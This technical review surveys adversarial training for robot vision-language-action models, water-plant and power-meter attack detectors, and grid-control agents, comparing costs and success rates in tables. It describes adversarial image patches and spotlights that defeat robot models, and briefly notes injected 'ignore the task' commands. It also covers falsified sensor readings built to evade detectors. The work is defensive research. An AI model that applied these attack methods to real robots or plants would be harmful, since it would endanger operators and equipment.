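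### Fine-tuning only the visual encoder

Xu and colleagues cut this cost by leaving the language model out of training altogether. They defend against printed patches by training the encoder to produce nearly the same embeddings with and without a patch:

$$\min_{E}\;\mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\alpha\,\|E(v)-E_0(v)\|_2^2+(1-\alpha)\,\|E(v\oplus\delta)-E_0(v)\|_2^2\Big]$$

Here v is a camera image, v ⊕ δ is the same image with a patch on it, E₀ is the original encoder and E is the encoder being trained. The first term preserves ordinary behaviour and the second provides robustness, with α = 0.5 weighting them equally. The language model still receives embeddings like those it was trained on, so it doesn't need retraining.

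The inner attack is also short. It takes one gradient step on the patch per update and carries the patch over to the next batch, much as free adversarial training does. It restarts from a random patch every 1,000 updates. By the count above, each example takes about nine passes through the encoder, which is less than a quarter of the arithmetic of an ordinary update to the whole model. Xu and colleagues don't report their hardware or GPU-hours.

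The tests used OpenVLA on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves household objects. LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks, and each task ran 50 times per test. Every adversarial patch covered about 5% of the image. The table gives success rates, and its last column shows those under UADA, an attack the encoder was not trained on.

| Suite | No patch, original | No patch, hardened | Training attack, original | Training attack, hardened | UADA, hardened |
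|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 85.9% | 82.1% | 0% | 60.6% | 34.6% |
| Object | 88.0% | 82.7% | 0% | 41.4% | 41.2% |
| Goal | 73.1% | 77.2% | 0% | 26.1% | 8.4% |
| Long | 51.9% | 51.0% | 0% | 8.8% | 2.6% |
| Average | 74.7% | 73.3% | 0% | 34.2% | 21.7% |

Hardening lowered nominal performance by only 1.5 points on average, but the robot still failed about two thirds of its tasks under attack. It did worst on the Long suite, probably because longer tasks give a patch more chances to cause a mistake that makes the task fail. Against patches of random noise, hardening raised the success rate from 53% to 73%, the same as with no patch. That result may be more useful to an operator who worries more about stickers and clutter than about sabotage.

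*Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also trains only the encoder. Patches can draw the model's attention away from the gripper and the object it should pick up, so the paper's method, SARF, adds a penalty when attention on a patched image differs from that of an unattacked copy of the model. To compute this penalty, each training step runs the frozen language model and sends gradients back through it, which loses much of the computation saved by training only the encoder.

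SARF raised OpenVLA's average success on LIBERO from 0% to 71.4% under a patch designed to capture attention. On a physical PiPER arm, success under attack rose from 23% to 65%, with 100 trials per condition.

### Other attacks and other tasks

SARF's extra computation provides protection against a wider range of patches. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the same group compared SARF with Xu and colleagues' method on the Goal suite. Xu and colleagues' method gave 60.4% success under the patches used in its training and 2.8% under the attention-capturing ones. SARF gave 74.6% and 73.0%, respectively.

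The 60.4% is more than twice what Xu and colleagues measured on that suite. The retest used patches computed against the original model, which may explain part of the gap. Protection fell when the researchers computed new patches against each hardened model. For OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA with two cameras, encoder fine-tuning had raised success on the Long suite from 10.0% to 85.2%, but the new patches reduced it to 43.8%. An operator who releases a hardened model's weights should plan for the lower figure.

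The main purpose of the study was to avoid repeating the 50,000 training steps for every task. Subtracting the original encoder's weights from the hardened one's gives an update, and an engineer can add that update to the encoder of a model trained for another task:

$$\Delta_i=\theta_i^{\text{hardened}}-\theta_i,\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}'=\theta_{\text{new}}+\lambda\,\frac{\Delta_1+\Delta_2}{2}$$

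Updates from the Spatial and Object suites pointed in almost unrelated directions, so their average was only 7.8 units long, whereas the updates themselves averaged 10.6. The factor λ = 1.35 restores the length. On OpenVLA-OFT, this gave the following success rates with patches in both camera views:

| Suite and encoder | No patch | Patch computed against the original model | Patch computed against the tested model |
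|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, original | 97.2% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Goal, hardened on Goal | 96.4% | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| Goal, borrowed update | 97.2% | 95.4% | 81.2% |
| Long, original | 93.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Long, hardened on Long | 92.6% | 85.2% | 43.8% |
| Long, borrowed update | 92.4% | 79.4% | 46.6% |

The borrowed update worked nearly as well as hardening each model separately. If two source runs can serve ten task-specific models, the total falls from 500,000 training steps to 100,000. Zhang and colleagues give the saving in steps, not GPU-hours. All the models must share the same encoder design and starting weights. The update also has the same weaknesses as the method that produced it, so an update borrowed from Xu and colleagues' method gave only 2.0% success on Goal against attention-capturing patches.

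On the PiPER arm, π0 completed 68.0% of runs without an adversarial patch and 20.3% with one. A borrowed update raised the completion rate with a patch to 45.8%, and separate hardening raised it to 48.5%. With 400 trials each, the 2.7-point difference between the two methods could be due to chance. The researchers report unattacked runs only for the original models, so it is unclear how much ordinary performance the physical robot lost.

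*Detect and Suppress* (2026) describes a patch defence for two other robot models, π0.5 and SmolVLA, that leaves their weights fixed. An operator who cannot change the model can therefore use this defence without adversarial fine-tuning, but it has to work while the robot runs.

### Learning robustness first and the task afterwards

Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *STRONG-VLA* that clean and damaged inputs create conflicting training goals, because a model should be sensitive to fine detail in clean inputs but not in damaged ones. They therefore train the model first for 50,000 steps on increasingly damaged images and instructions, then for 8,000 steps on clean data at a tenth of the learning rate.

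The method picks the damage at random from preset types, such as noise, covered areas, shifted images and misleading text. It runs no inner attack, so it is closer to domain randomisation than to adversarial training. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA with LoRA on L40S GPUs but do not report the training time. Under the assumptions of the estimate above, 58,000 steps without an inner attack would take about 11 GPU-hours, compared with 103 for 50,000 steps with a ten-step attack.

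They compared several versions of OpenVLA on LIBERO, and "new" in the table marks types of damage missing from training.

| Training | Text damage | New text damage | Image damage | New image damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.1% | 44.9% | 47.0% | 68.6% |
| Clean and damaged data mixed | 65.6% | 52.7% | 51.1% | 67.4% |
| First stage only | 60.3% | 51.3% | 45.0% | 64.8% |
| Both stages | 68.1% | 55.8% | 51.3% | 68.6% |

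Separating the stages improved results by 0.1 to 3.1 points over mixing the data, so most of the improvement came from the damaged data itself. The researchers' measurements also weaken their explanation. In the original model, the gradients for clean and damaged inputs had a cosine similarity of 0.09 for text and 0.51 for images. Negative values would mean that improving one made the other worse, so these positive values suggest that the two goals were loosely related rather than opposed.

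Adversarial fine-tuning lowered nominal success by one point for OpenVLA and 0.75 points for OpenVLA-OFT, and raised it by 2.75 points for π0. It improved the models' handling of altered instructions much more than their handling of altered images. Added commands, such as an order to ignore the task, cut OpenVLA-OFT's success to 1.5% on average, and fine-tuning raised it to 80.8%. In a separate comparison under heavier pixel noise, the fine-tuned OpenVLA succeeded in 1.0% of runs, compared with 60.9% for RobustVLA, a method that trains on stronger noise.

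In a small trial on a physical arm, the number of successful runs with altered images rose from 29 to 42 out of 60. Without any disturbance, it fell from 18 to 16 out of 20, but 20 runs are too few to tell whether the robot got worse.

Robustness training can take longer even without an inner attack. *ROAD-VLA* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method tested under changing visual noise, took 40.8 hours to train on one H100, compared with 25.4 for ordinary PPO. The extra time went into computing a corrected version of the policy's output and training the policy to match it.

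### Storing attacked images

Another way to keep the attack out of the training loop is to attack a set of images once and store the results. In *Beyond Language Priors*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) timed this on LLaVA, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images but does not control a robot. A 100-step PGD attack took about 15 seconds per image on an A100 GPU, or 12.5 hours for 3,000 images. Training then took 32 minutes, compared with 31 for ordinary fine-tuning.

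The overhead factor is 1.05 for training time alone and about 25 with the attack included. Storing the images saves time only if a team reuses them many times, for instance while trying out training settings. Over ten runs, the factor falls to about 3.5. Stored images also go out of date as the weights change, so the final model may resist them and still fail against a new attack. The study's results cannot show whether this happens, because the training was meant to stop the model from reporting objects that are not there. Accuracy on such questions rose from 84.2% to 88.1%.

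Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Adversarial-Robust Vision-Language-Action Model for Robotic Manipulation*, added altered images to the training data of a robot model meant for farming. They randomly changed the colour, lighting and noise in simulated camera images, without searching for the most harmful change. The average error in the predicted action was 0.0826 with standard training and 0.0695 with the altered images. It fell to 0.0647 when the model also received measurements of how unusual each image looked and learned to explain the disturbance in words.

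Nearly three quarters of that improvement came from the altered images alone. Kim and colleagues report no task success rates, robot trials or training costs. A lower average error does not necessarily mean more completed tasks, because a robot can correct many small errors but may drop an object after one large one.

### Robustness to lighting and the loss of colour

Watanabe and colleagues tried to protect SmolVLA, a smaller robot model, against coloured spotlights. They wrote the defence as a min-max problem but judged that the exact inner search would take too much computation for models of this kind, so they drew lighting changes at random. Training took about 114 hours on one RTX A5000 GPU with or without these changes. If a ten-step attack multiplied that time by 7.7, training one model would take more than five weeks. But random changes to training images can also teach a model to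 ignore information it needs.

The first version varied hue over the full colour circle, along with saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. The hardened model learned to do without colour, but this did not show in its LIBERO scores because the benchmark's tasks seldom depend on telling identical shapes apart by colour. In the Spatial suite, the worst spotlight cut the ordinary model's success rate from 81.2% to zero, while the hardened model scored 79.4% in normal light and 78.8% under attack. With all colour removed from the images, the ordinary model failed every time, but the hardened model still succeeded in 80.1% of runs.

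The researchers instructed a physical robot arm to pick up either a red or a blue ball of the same shape. Their second version, ChromaGuard, varied the other properties during training but left hue unchanged. Each figure in the table comes from 80 trials.

| Model and training | Normal light | Spotlight attack |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, standard | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| SmolVLA, all colours varied | 48.8% | 37.5% |
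| SmolVLA, ChromaGuard | 95.0% | 88.8% |
| π0.5, standard | 47.5% | 18.8% |
| π0.5, all colours varied | 40.0% | 47.5% |
| π0.5, ChromaGuard | 51.3% | 55.0% |

The first hardened SmolVLA succeeded 48.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected from a robot that always grasped one of the two balls but could not tell their colours apart. In normal light, it chose the wrong colour in 90% of its failures. A robot that sorts colour-coded cables or parts could therefore pass a standard benchmark after adversarial fine-tuning and still make frequent mistakes at work.

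ChromaGuard fixed the problem for SmolVLA without significant extra training compute. It helped π0.5 much less, and that model confused the colours even with standard training. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that π0.5's pretraining is the cause. An engineer should therefore check that a model uses colour both before and after hardening it. The greyscale test needs no retraining, only another set of simulated runs, which took the researchers 2 to 11.5 hours per suite on one GPU.

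## Industrial attack detectors: evidence from plant data and testbeds

A plant's attack detector is tiny compared with OpenVLA and takes little computation to train. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that, on a laptop, computing adversarial attacks on several days of water-plant records took four to six hours, and training a network to recognise the altered records took six minutes. Examples of real attacks are much harder to get than GPU time, so research on hardening these detectors largely focuses on ways to generate more attack examples.

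### How a detector learns normal behaviour

Most detectors learn from records of ordinary operation. Some reproduce the current readings, as in the design that Erba and colleagues attacked, while others predict the next ones. Jia and colleagues used a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, to predict each second of plant data from the previous 12. The detector then adds up the prediction errors for each sensor:

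$$S_i=\max(0,\;S_{i-1}+d_i-c)$$

Here d_i is the predicted value minus the actual reading, and c is an allowance for ordinary errors. The detector raises an alarm when S passes a limit. A second sum covers readings above the prediction. If c is 0.5, the limit is 50 and a tank's level reading stays 3 millimetres below the prediction, S grows by 2.5 a second and reaches the limit after 20 seconds. Brief sensor noise leaves S near zero.

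A detector trained only on normal data may still need recorded attacks to set its alarm threshold. A lower threshold catches attacks sooner but causes more false alarms. Jia and colleagues set theirs using labelled attacks.

### The shortage of attack data

Much of the research uses SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore built for security experiments. Its public dataset covers seven days of normal operation and a further period in which researchers carried out 36 attacks. This second part has 449,919 records, one per second, of which 53,900 were recorded during attacks, an average of about 1,500 per attack. Neighbouring records are nearly identical, so the effective number of attack examples is closer to 36 than to 53,900.

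An operator cannot easily collect more attack data, because attacking a working plant can damage equipment or stop production. Data from elsewhere may not help much either, since each plant has its own sensors and processes. Jia and colleagues built the same kind of detector for a second testbed, a water-distribution network with 121 signals to SWaT's 51. Before any adversarial attack, this detector was 71.4% accurate, compared with 89.4% for the one at SWaT.

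### Readings that no plant could produce

An engineer can create extra examples by altering recorded data, but the altered signals still have to obey physics. In a tank with a base of one square metre, for example, each litre of water raises the level by one millimetre. If water flows in at one litre per second and none flows out, the level rises from 500 to 501 millimetres in one second.

An attacker who can change each new reading by 1% might report a level of 506 millimetres and an inflow of 0.99 litres per second. The level appears to have risen by six millimetres, which would take six litres, but the flow meter shows less than one. Both changes are small, but a real tank could not produce these two readings together.

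For a tank with base area A, level h and flows q, the true values satisfy

$$A\,(h_{t+1}-h_t)=(q_{\text{in}}-q_{\text{out}})\,\Delta t$$

where Δt is the time between readings. Because the equation is linear, the attacker's changes δ have to satisfy it too:

$$A\,(\delta^{h}_{t+1}-\delta^{h}_{t})=(\delta^{\text{in}}-\delta^{\text{out}})\,\Delta t$$

The attacker can choose two of the three new changes at each step, and the equation determines the third, apart from some slack for sensor noise. Valves and pumps restrict the attacker further, since water cannot flow through a closed valve.

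Many plants already check such relationships. SWaT has 23 rules, one of which requires the inlet valve to be open 12 seconds after the tank level falls to 500 millimetres. Jia and colleagues changed sensor readings by 10% and altered valve and pump states, which cut the detector's accuracy from 89.4% to 28.8%. The rules caught 88% of these attacks, and accuracy recovered to 86.1%. Accuracy fell to 39.6% when a genetic algorithm searched for valve and pump states that passed the rules. Rule checking is therefore a first defence that requires little computation, but it is not sufficient on its own.

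### Running the attacks on a simulated plant

Another way to get consistent data is to carry out an attack and record how the plant responds. In *Developing a Strong CPS Defender*, Hu, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) did this with a system called Evo-Defender. They injected 336 attacks into the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant, and 300 into a physical workstation where a robotic arm stacks six plastic blocks into a pyramid.

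These attacks are large manipulations of the plant, with no small attack budget on the detector's input. One reversed the sign of a setting in the reactor's temperature controller, so that it heated the reactor when it should have cooled it. Another kept the workstation's conveyor running until the blocks jammed. Training goes as follows:

1. Train a network to predict what a manipulation would do to the plant. For the chemical process, this took 30 recorded runs.
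2. Generate 100 candidate attacks, score their predicted effects and pick one at random, with better chances for higher scores. A genetic algorithm can improve the candidates first.
3. Run the plant under the chosen attack.
4. Let the current detector, which starts as a small network with random weights, classify the recording, and keep the parts it gets wrong.
5. Retrain the detector on those errors together with a stored sample of earlier data, then start the next round.

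The score has two parts. One rewards attacks that differ from earlier ones, and the other rewards readings close to or beyond a safety limit. For a reading v inside a safe range from L to H, the second part is

$$f(v)=1-\frac{\min(v-L,\;H-v)}{H-L}$$

With a safe range of 0 to 100, a reading of 50 scores 0.5 and a reading of 90 scores 0.9. Readings outside the range score above 1. Neither part measures whether the detector would miss the attack, so this search is not an inner attack in the usual sense. The detector's weaknesses affect training only through the errors kept in step 4.

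Retraining on recent errors can make a network forget older attacks, so Hu and colleagues store earlier examples. They also penalise differences in accuracy between the two classes and reset neurons that have stopped contributing.

### The cost of generating attacks

Finding an attack takes up to 10 seconds, so finding all 336 chemical-plant attacks takes less than an hour. Running them takes much longer, because each run covers 5 to 12 hours of plant operation, or 70 to 168 days in total. A simulator can shorten this, but Hu and colleagues do not report how long the simulations or the detector's updates took. Without a simulator, an operator would need that much time on the real plant, and about nine in ten of the attacks ended in a shutdown.

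Evo-Defender also reduced the data needed. On the chemical process, the detector reached a set level of performance after 68 recorded runs, compared with 224 for a version of Evo-Defender without the stored examples, the balance penalty and the neuron resets. Hu and colleagues report this as a 69.6% saving, but the comparison doesn't measure how much data other detectors need. The saving could be larger, because the stripped-down version seems to have used all the available runs without reaching the target. On the robot workstation, the saving was only 26%, from 156 runs to 115.

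Each run takes at least five hours, so avoiding 156 runs saves at least 32 days of chemical-plant operation. This saving matters far more than the time needed to train a small network. But some combinations of model width and window length failed to converge even after repeated training, so an engineer should allow for extra attempts.

### Accuracy when most records are normal

Evo-Defender classified 92.03% of short stretches of data correctly on the chemical process and 89.59% on the workstation. The first figure is less impressive than the second because attacks made up only about 11% of the chemical data, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored about 89% on that data.

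The same problem affects a study of SWaT. In *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) altered records from the plant's attack dataset to make 112,480 new training examples. Their method uses gradients to find the signal that most influences a network to change its classification from "attack" to "normal", alters that signal slightly, and repeats the process until the classification changes. They added the altered records to 410,400 normal ones and trained three kinds of classifier based on decision trees. They report 95% accuracy for the best one.

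| Detector and data | Accuracy if no alarm is ever raised | Accuracy | Attack data detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo-Defender, chemical process | about 89% | 92.0% | 36% |
| Evo-Defender, robot workstation | about 58% | 89.6% | 75% |
| Mustafa and colleagues, SWaT | 88% | 95.6% | 63% |

The figures of 89% and 58% follow from the accuracy, precision and recall that Hu and colleagues report.

The SWaT classifier missed more than a third of the attack records, although it raised no false alarms in about 110 hours of normal records. A second classifier flagged nothing and still had 88% accuracy. A third classifier detected 31,973 of the 53,900 attack records in its best run and 46 in its worst.

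Mustafa and colleagues describe the test attacks as unseen, but they made the training examples by altering records from the same 36 attacks. The detection rate for a new kind of attack could therefore be well below 63%. Their method also does not ensure that the altered readings are physically consistent. The test attacks date from 2015, so they could not have been adapted to the new classifiers.

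### Detecting whole attacks

An operator needs to know that an attack is under way but can tolerate a detector that misses parts of it. Hu and colleagues therefore also scored detection per attack, and counted a recording as attacked only if it contained a long run of consecutive alarms. The table compares Evo-Defender with an LSTM, a recurrent network that predicts the next readings, on attacks left out of training.

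| Detector | Chemical process: detected | Chemical process: false alarms | Workstation: detected | Workstation: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo-Defender | 89 of 103 | 7 of 103 | 38 of 44 | 0 of 44 |
| LSTM predictor | 103 of 103 | 36 of 103 | 14 of 44 | 0 of 44 |

Evo-Defender was clearly better on the workstation. Most of the arm's signals are on-off values, and an attack may change only a few of them, so the total prediction error stays small. On the chemical process, the LSTM caught every attack but gave false alarms in a third of the recordings, partly because it reacted to harmless sensor drift. Operators might still prefer the LSTM at a plant where a missed attack could cause an explosion.

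The comparison also favours Evo-Defender because it trained on attacks from the same generator that produced the test set, whereas detectors like the LSTM normally learn only from ordinary operation. Hu and colleagues generated the test attacks separately from the training attacks but did not design them to evade the trained detector. An intruder who falsified readings to hide an attack from Evo-Defender might succeed more often than the test attacks did.

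### Surges in household power use

An attacker who controls many air conditioners and water heaters can disturb the grid without falsifying any readings, by switching them on together. In *Mitigating Over-Generalization in Anomalous Power Consumption Detection using Adversarial Training*, Madabhushi and Dewri hardened detectors that each monitor a single household's meter. Each detector predicts the next minute's consumption from the previous 60 minutes and raises an alarm if the error is unusually large. But the prediction can rise along with a surge, which shrinks the error and leads the detector to treat the surge as normal.

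To prevent this, Madabhushi and Dewri changed the last of the 60 readings by 4 to 13 kilowatts in 5% of the training examples and kept the true consumption as the correct answer. They used FGSM and PGD with the sign reversed, so the change reduces the prediction error rather than increasing it as in the usual min-max objective. The table gives average results over 2,000 attack patterns for three detectors: a simple feed-forward network, an LSTM, and an LSTM with convolutional layers.

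| Detector | Detected: ordinary | Detected: FGSM | Detected: PGD | False alarms: ordinary | False alarms: FGSM | False alarms: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 55.3% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 48.4% | 5.0% | 4.6% |
| LSTM | 51.4% | 95.1% | 55.7% | 44.1% | 12.2% | 38.7% |
| Convolutional LSTM | 96.4% | 96.1% | 96.3% | 5.9% | 5.3% | 5.3% |

After adversarial training, the simple network performed about as well as the convolutional LSTM, which uses 180 times as much memory. Adversarial training can therefore reduce the memory needed to run a detector on a cheap meter. Training with more attack steps did not reliably help, since the LSTM gained much less from PGD, which takes several steps, than from FGSM, which takes one.

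For training the simple network, random changes of 4 to 13 kilowatts worked about as well as gradient attacks, probably because there is only one reading to alter and the gradient indicates little more than whether to raise or lower it. Random changes helped the LSTM less than FGSM did and made the convolutional LSTM worse. Madabhushi and Dewri do not measure how much training time random changes save.

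A 5% false-alarm rate is still high for a detector that makes a decision every minute. It means 72 false alarms in a day without attacks, so an operator would have to group alarms as Hu and colleagues did.

The test attacks followed preset patterns that added between 1 and 100 kilowatts, and none adapted to the hardened detector. Many added far more power than an ordinary home could use. When the added power rose gradually, the FGSM-trained simple network detected 79.6% of attacked readings instead of 98.6%. An attacker who knew about the detector would probably choose a gradual increase.

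After training on one household, the simple network detected at least 99% of sudden surges in data from a home in Mexico and another in Norway, without retraining. A meter records one signal with much the same meaning everywhere, so this result gives little reason to expect a detector to transfer between chemical plants.

### Switching between ordinary and hardened models

Some earlier work tried to avoid losing performance on normal inputs by using a hardened model only when an attack seems to be happening. *DODEM* (Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli, 2023) applied this idea to models that predict how long simulated aircraft engines will run before failing. A separate detector sends inputs it labels as attacked to an adversarially retrained model and the rest to the ordinary model.

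Ordinary training took up to 150 epochs and retraining took 30 more, with altered examples making up only 1% of the training data. Retraining reduced the prediction error on attacked inputs by 40% on average but increased it on clean ones. On mixtures of clean and attacked data, switching between the original and retrained models gave an error up to 52% lower than using the retrained model alone.

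Gungor and colleagues also found that engineers can compute attacks using data from other engines. They trained one network on the engine data they wanted to protect and another on data from a different set of engines. Attacks computed on the second network raised the error more, in one case to 79.9 instead of 46.7. A plant with few records of its own might therefore use data from similar machines if they have the same sensors.

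The switch works worst when attacks are rare, as they are in real plants. On one dataset, its detection score was 98% when a fifth of the inputs were attacks but 78% when only 1% were. That score gives more weight to missed attacks than to false alarms, even though each false alarm sends a clean input to the less accurate model. The test attacks targeted the prediction models, not the switch. An attacker who also fooled the switch would have to defeat only the ordinary model.

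### Attacks recomputed against the hardened detector

The defence that Jia and colleagues trained in six minutes was a separate network that learned to tell altered SWaT records from original ones. Its protection depended on the size of the changes used in training. After training on 10% changes to the sensors, it recognised such changes with 99% accuracy. Its accuracy on 1% changes was only 50%, because it labelled every record in that test as original and so missed every attack. Training on 1% changes worked better, with 99% accuracy on sensor changes of either size and 78% to 96% when the attack also altered valves and pumps.

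Jia and colleagues concluded that a neural-network defence does not generalise to other systems or attacks. Their results support only the claim about attacks, because they tested each defence on the same plant they had trained it on. They also computed the attacks against the original detector and did not update them to fool the defence network.

Flatscher, Stojanović and Özdenizci ran a stricter test in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Anomaly Detection-Based IDS in OT Environments* (2024). Using data from a simulated water-distribution system, they hardened an autoencoder, a network that compresses plant readings and then reconstructs them. They trained one version on PGD attacks and another on random noise, which takes less computation. They then ran a new PGD attack of up to 10,000 steps against each finished model. The table shows how often the attack failed to hide an intrusion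 and how large a change it needed when it succeeded.

| Signals the attacker can change | Failed: ordinary | Failed: PGD-trained | Failed: noise-trained | Change needed: ordinary | Change needed: PGD-trained | Change needed: noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 (all) | 22.7% | 18.3% | 22.0% | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.009 |
| 37 | 24.7% | 18.8% | 21.5% | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| 25 | 26.7% | 22.5% | 25.7% | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
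| 13 | 42.1% | 44.3% | 39.1% | 0.002 | 0.021 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 60.9% | 58.2% | 61.3% | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Neither method was consistently better. Against the PGD-trained model, the attack needed a larger average change in three of the five cases but failed less often in four. The two measures can conflict because the average includes only successful attacks, so it rises when an attack succeeds only after a large change but not when an attack fails.

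The differences in failure rates are small. All 407 attacked samples come from seven simulated intrusions, an average of about 58 each. The largest gap between the ordinary and PGD-trained models is 5.9 percentage points, or 24 samples, so a single intrusion could account for it. The attack ignored physical limits, and a real intruder whose readings had to be consistent would probably fail more often.

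Flatscher and colleagues report F1 scores, which reflect both missed attacks and false alarms, but they do not give false-alarm rates. On unaltered data, the F1 score was 0.668 for the ordinary model, 0.678 after PGD training and 0.656 after noise training, so neither kind of training had much effect on it.

In the last row of the table, where the attack could change one signal, it hid about 39% of the samples from the ordinary model. The average change was practically zero, so the detector had probably missed most of these samples before the attack altered them. Improving how such a detector catches ordinary attacks is likely to help more than further adversarial training.

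## Power-grid controllers: how cost grows with the size of the system

Adversarially training a neural network to control a power grid takes more computation as the grid grows, even if the network has only a few layers. A larger grid takes longer to simulate, has more lines for an attacker to cut, and gives the controller more switches to choose from.

### What the controller does

Much of the research uses Grid2Op, a simulator from the French grid operator RTE. Every five minutes of simulated time, the controller observes generation, demand and the load on each line, then acts or does nothing. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of action. The controller can switch lines on or off, or move equipment between a substation's two busbars (the conductors that connect the equipment there), at almost no cost. It can also change how much the generators produce,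 which is expensive.

A line that stays overloaded disconnects, and its power shifts to other lines, which may then overload. The run ends in a blackout if demand goes unmet or part of the grid becomes isolated. An opponent makes the task harder by disconnecting a line without warning and keeping it out of service for a while.

After each step the simulator has to solve the power flow, meaning it finds the voltages that fit the power entering and leaving the grid at every bus (connection point). Öz, Hörter and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Power-Flow Optimization*, write this as

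$$S = V\,(YV)^*$$

where S lists the power at each bus, V the voltages and Y how easily current flows between buses. The star marks the complex conjugate, which is needed because alternating current has a phase as well as a size. The equation is not linear, so the standard Newton-Raphson method starts from a guess and computes the mismatch F between the two sides. It then solves

$$J\,\Delta V=-F(V)$$

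for a correction ΔV, where J describes how the mismatch responds to each voltage. A few rounds are usually enough.

Each bus connects to only a few others, so most entries of J are zero. At best, the time for one round grows in proportion to the size of the grid. But solving the equation turns some of the zeros into nonzero values, so time and memory can grow faster. Grids used in research typically have between 5 and 118 buses. A standard model of the European transmission network has 9,241, and the eastern North American grid has about 80,000.

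### Counting the attacks

An opponent that disconnects one of L lines has L choices, and one that disconnects two has L(L−1)/2. The 59-line benchmark grid has 1,711 such pairs.

| Grid | Lines | Choices of one line | Choices of two lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 20 | 20 | 190 |
| 36 substations | 59 | 59 | 1,711 |
| 118 substations | 186 | 186 | 17,205 |
| Illustrative large grid | 10,000 | 10,000 | about 50 million |

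Checking every possible outage takes one power-flow calculation for each line, or for each pair of lines if two fail together. If the number of lines and the time per calculation both grow in proportion to the grid, a grid ten times larger takes 100 times as long to check for single outages and about 1,000 times as long for pairs.

In adversarial training, the controller needs some experience of each outage, though not at every step. Suppose the opponent attacks once a day, a day has 288 steps, and the controller should meet each attack 100 times. Training then requires 288,000 environment steps for ten attackable lines, 5.4 million for 186 lines, and 496 million if each attack instead disables a pair of those 186 lines. A controller that treats similar lines alike would need fewer steps.

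The opponent also chooses when to attack. With ten lines and 288 possible times a day, it has 2,880 daily options and about 10²⁴ possible attack sequences in a week. That is too many to enumerate, so an engineer has to draw attacks at random or train an adversary to find damaging ones.

### From online simulation to offline training

Grid operators follow the N−1 rule, which requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any single component. They check this by simulating outages in advance. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) argued that these checks were becoming too slow because operators were moving from updates every three hours to every 15 minutes.

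If one power-flow calculation takes a millisecond, checking 186 single outages at each quarter-hour of the next day takes 18 seconds. Repeating the check for 50 possible responses takes 15 minutes, which is the entire interval between updates. Checking every pair of outages for just one response takes 28 minutes. More processors would shorten these times, but a larger grid would lengthen them.

The team at RTE proposed exposing the controller to outages during training instead, so that it would not have to simulate them in use. In tests on a 14-bus grid, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measured two to three milliseconds per decision for trained networks, but those controllers survived less than 5% of the steps when an opponent was present. Skipping the simulation also removes the check on each particular outage, which the controller may never have learned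 to handle.

Omnes and colleagues used an opponent with a fixed policy. Once every 24 hours, at a random moment, it disconnected one of ten lines for four hours. The probability of choosing line *i* was proportional to

$$\frac{\rho_{i,t}}{\alpha_i}$$

where ρ is the line's current load as a share of its capacity and α is its average load. A line at 80% that usually runs at 40% was therefore twice as likely to fail as one that always runs at 80%. Like domain randomisation, this opponent needs no training and adds almost no computation per step.

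RTE used it in a 2020 competition and compared the entries with one from an earlier competition that had no opponent. A controller that does nothing scores 0, and one that completes the run scores 80.

| Controller | Trained with the opponent | Score without opponent | Score with opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| rl_agnet | yes | 71.2 | 61.1 |
| binbinchen | yes | 64.0 | 52.4 |
| lujixiang | yes | 73.7 | 45.0 |
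| zenghsh3 | no | 58.2 | 19.1 |

The controller trained without the opponent lost the most under attack, but it is only one controller, and different teams built the four controllers. Omnes and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is inconclusive.

A further test simulated the loss of each attackable line at every step, to see whether the grid was prepared for it. Only rl_agnet did clearly better than a simple baseline controller. The other two may have relied on repairing the damage afterwards, which this test did not measure. The test covered 24 weeks of operation, with ten lines and 2,016 steps a week. That takes about 484,000 simulated outages per controller, so testing offsets some of the computation saved in operation.

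### A learned opponent and ten test episodes

In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) replaced the fixed opponent with an adversary policy, a method also used for simulated robots. The adversary could disconnect a line every 50 steps, choosing from about a sixth of the 59 lines. They trained it against a competition-winning controller and then froze it.

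The controller trained for 100 epochs without attacks, because adversarial training from random weights had proved difficult, and then for another 100 against the frozen adversary. An epoch here is one round of collecting runs and updating the policy. Adversarial training therefore doubled the controller's epochs, and the adversary also had to be trained. The paper gives no training times.

Each test run lasted up to 864 steps, or three days. The table gives the average number of steps before a blackout.

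| Opponent in training | Score without attack | Steps: no attack | Steps: weighted random attack | Steps: learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | 738 | 44 | 46 |
| Random | 42.2 | 746 | 141 | 24 |
| Weighted random (as at RTE) | 44.9 | 776 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned | 56.3 | 864 | 419 | 333 |

The controller trained against the learned adversary had no blackouts in ten test episodes without attacks, and its nominal performance improved, whereas hardening reduced the person-following robot's performance. Controllers hardened against random opponents improved much less, which suggests that the learned adversary itself helped, although extra training may also have contributed, since the hardened controller trained for 200 epochs. Practice with line failures may also have helped because they occur in ordinary operation, as pushes do for a legged robot.

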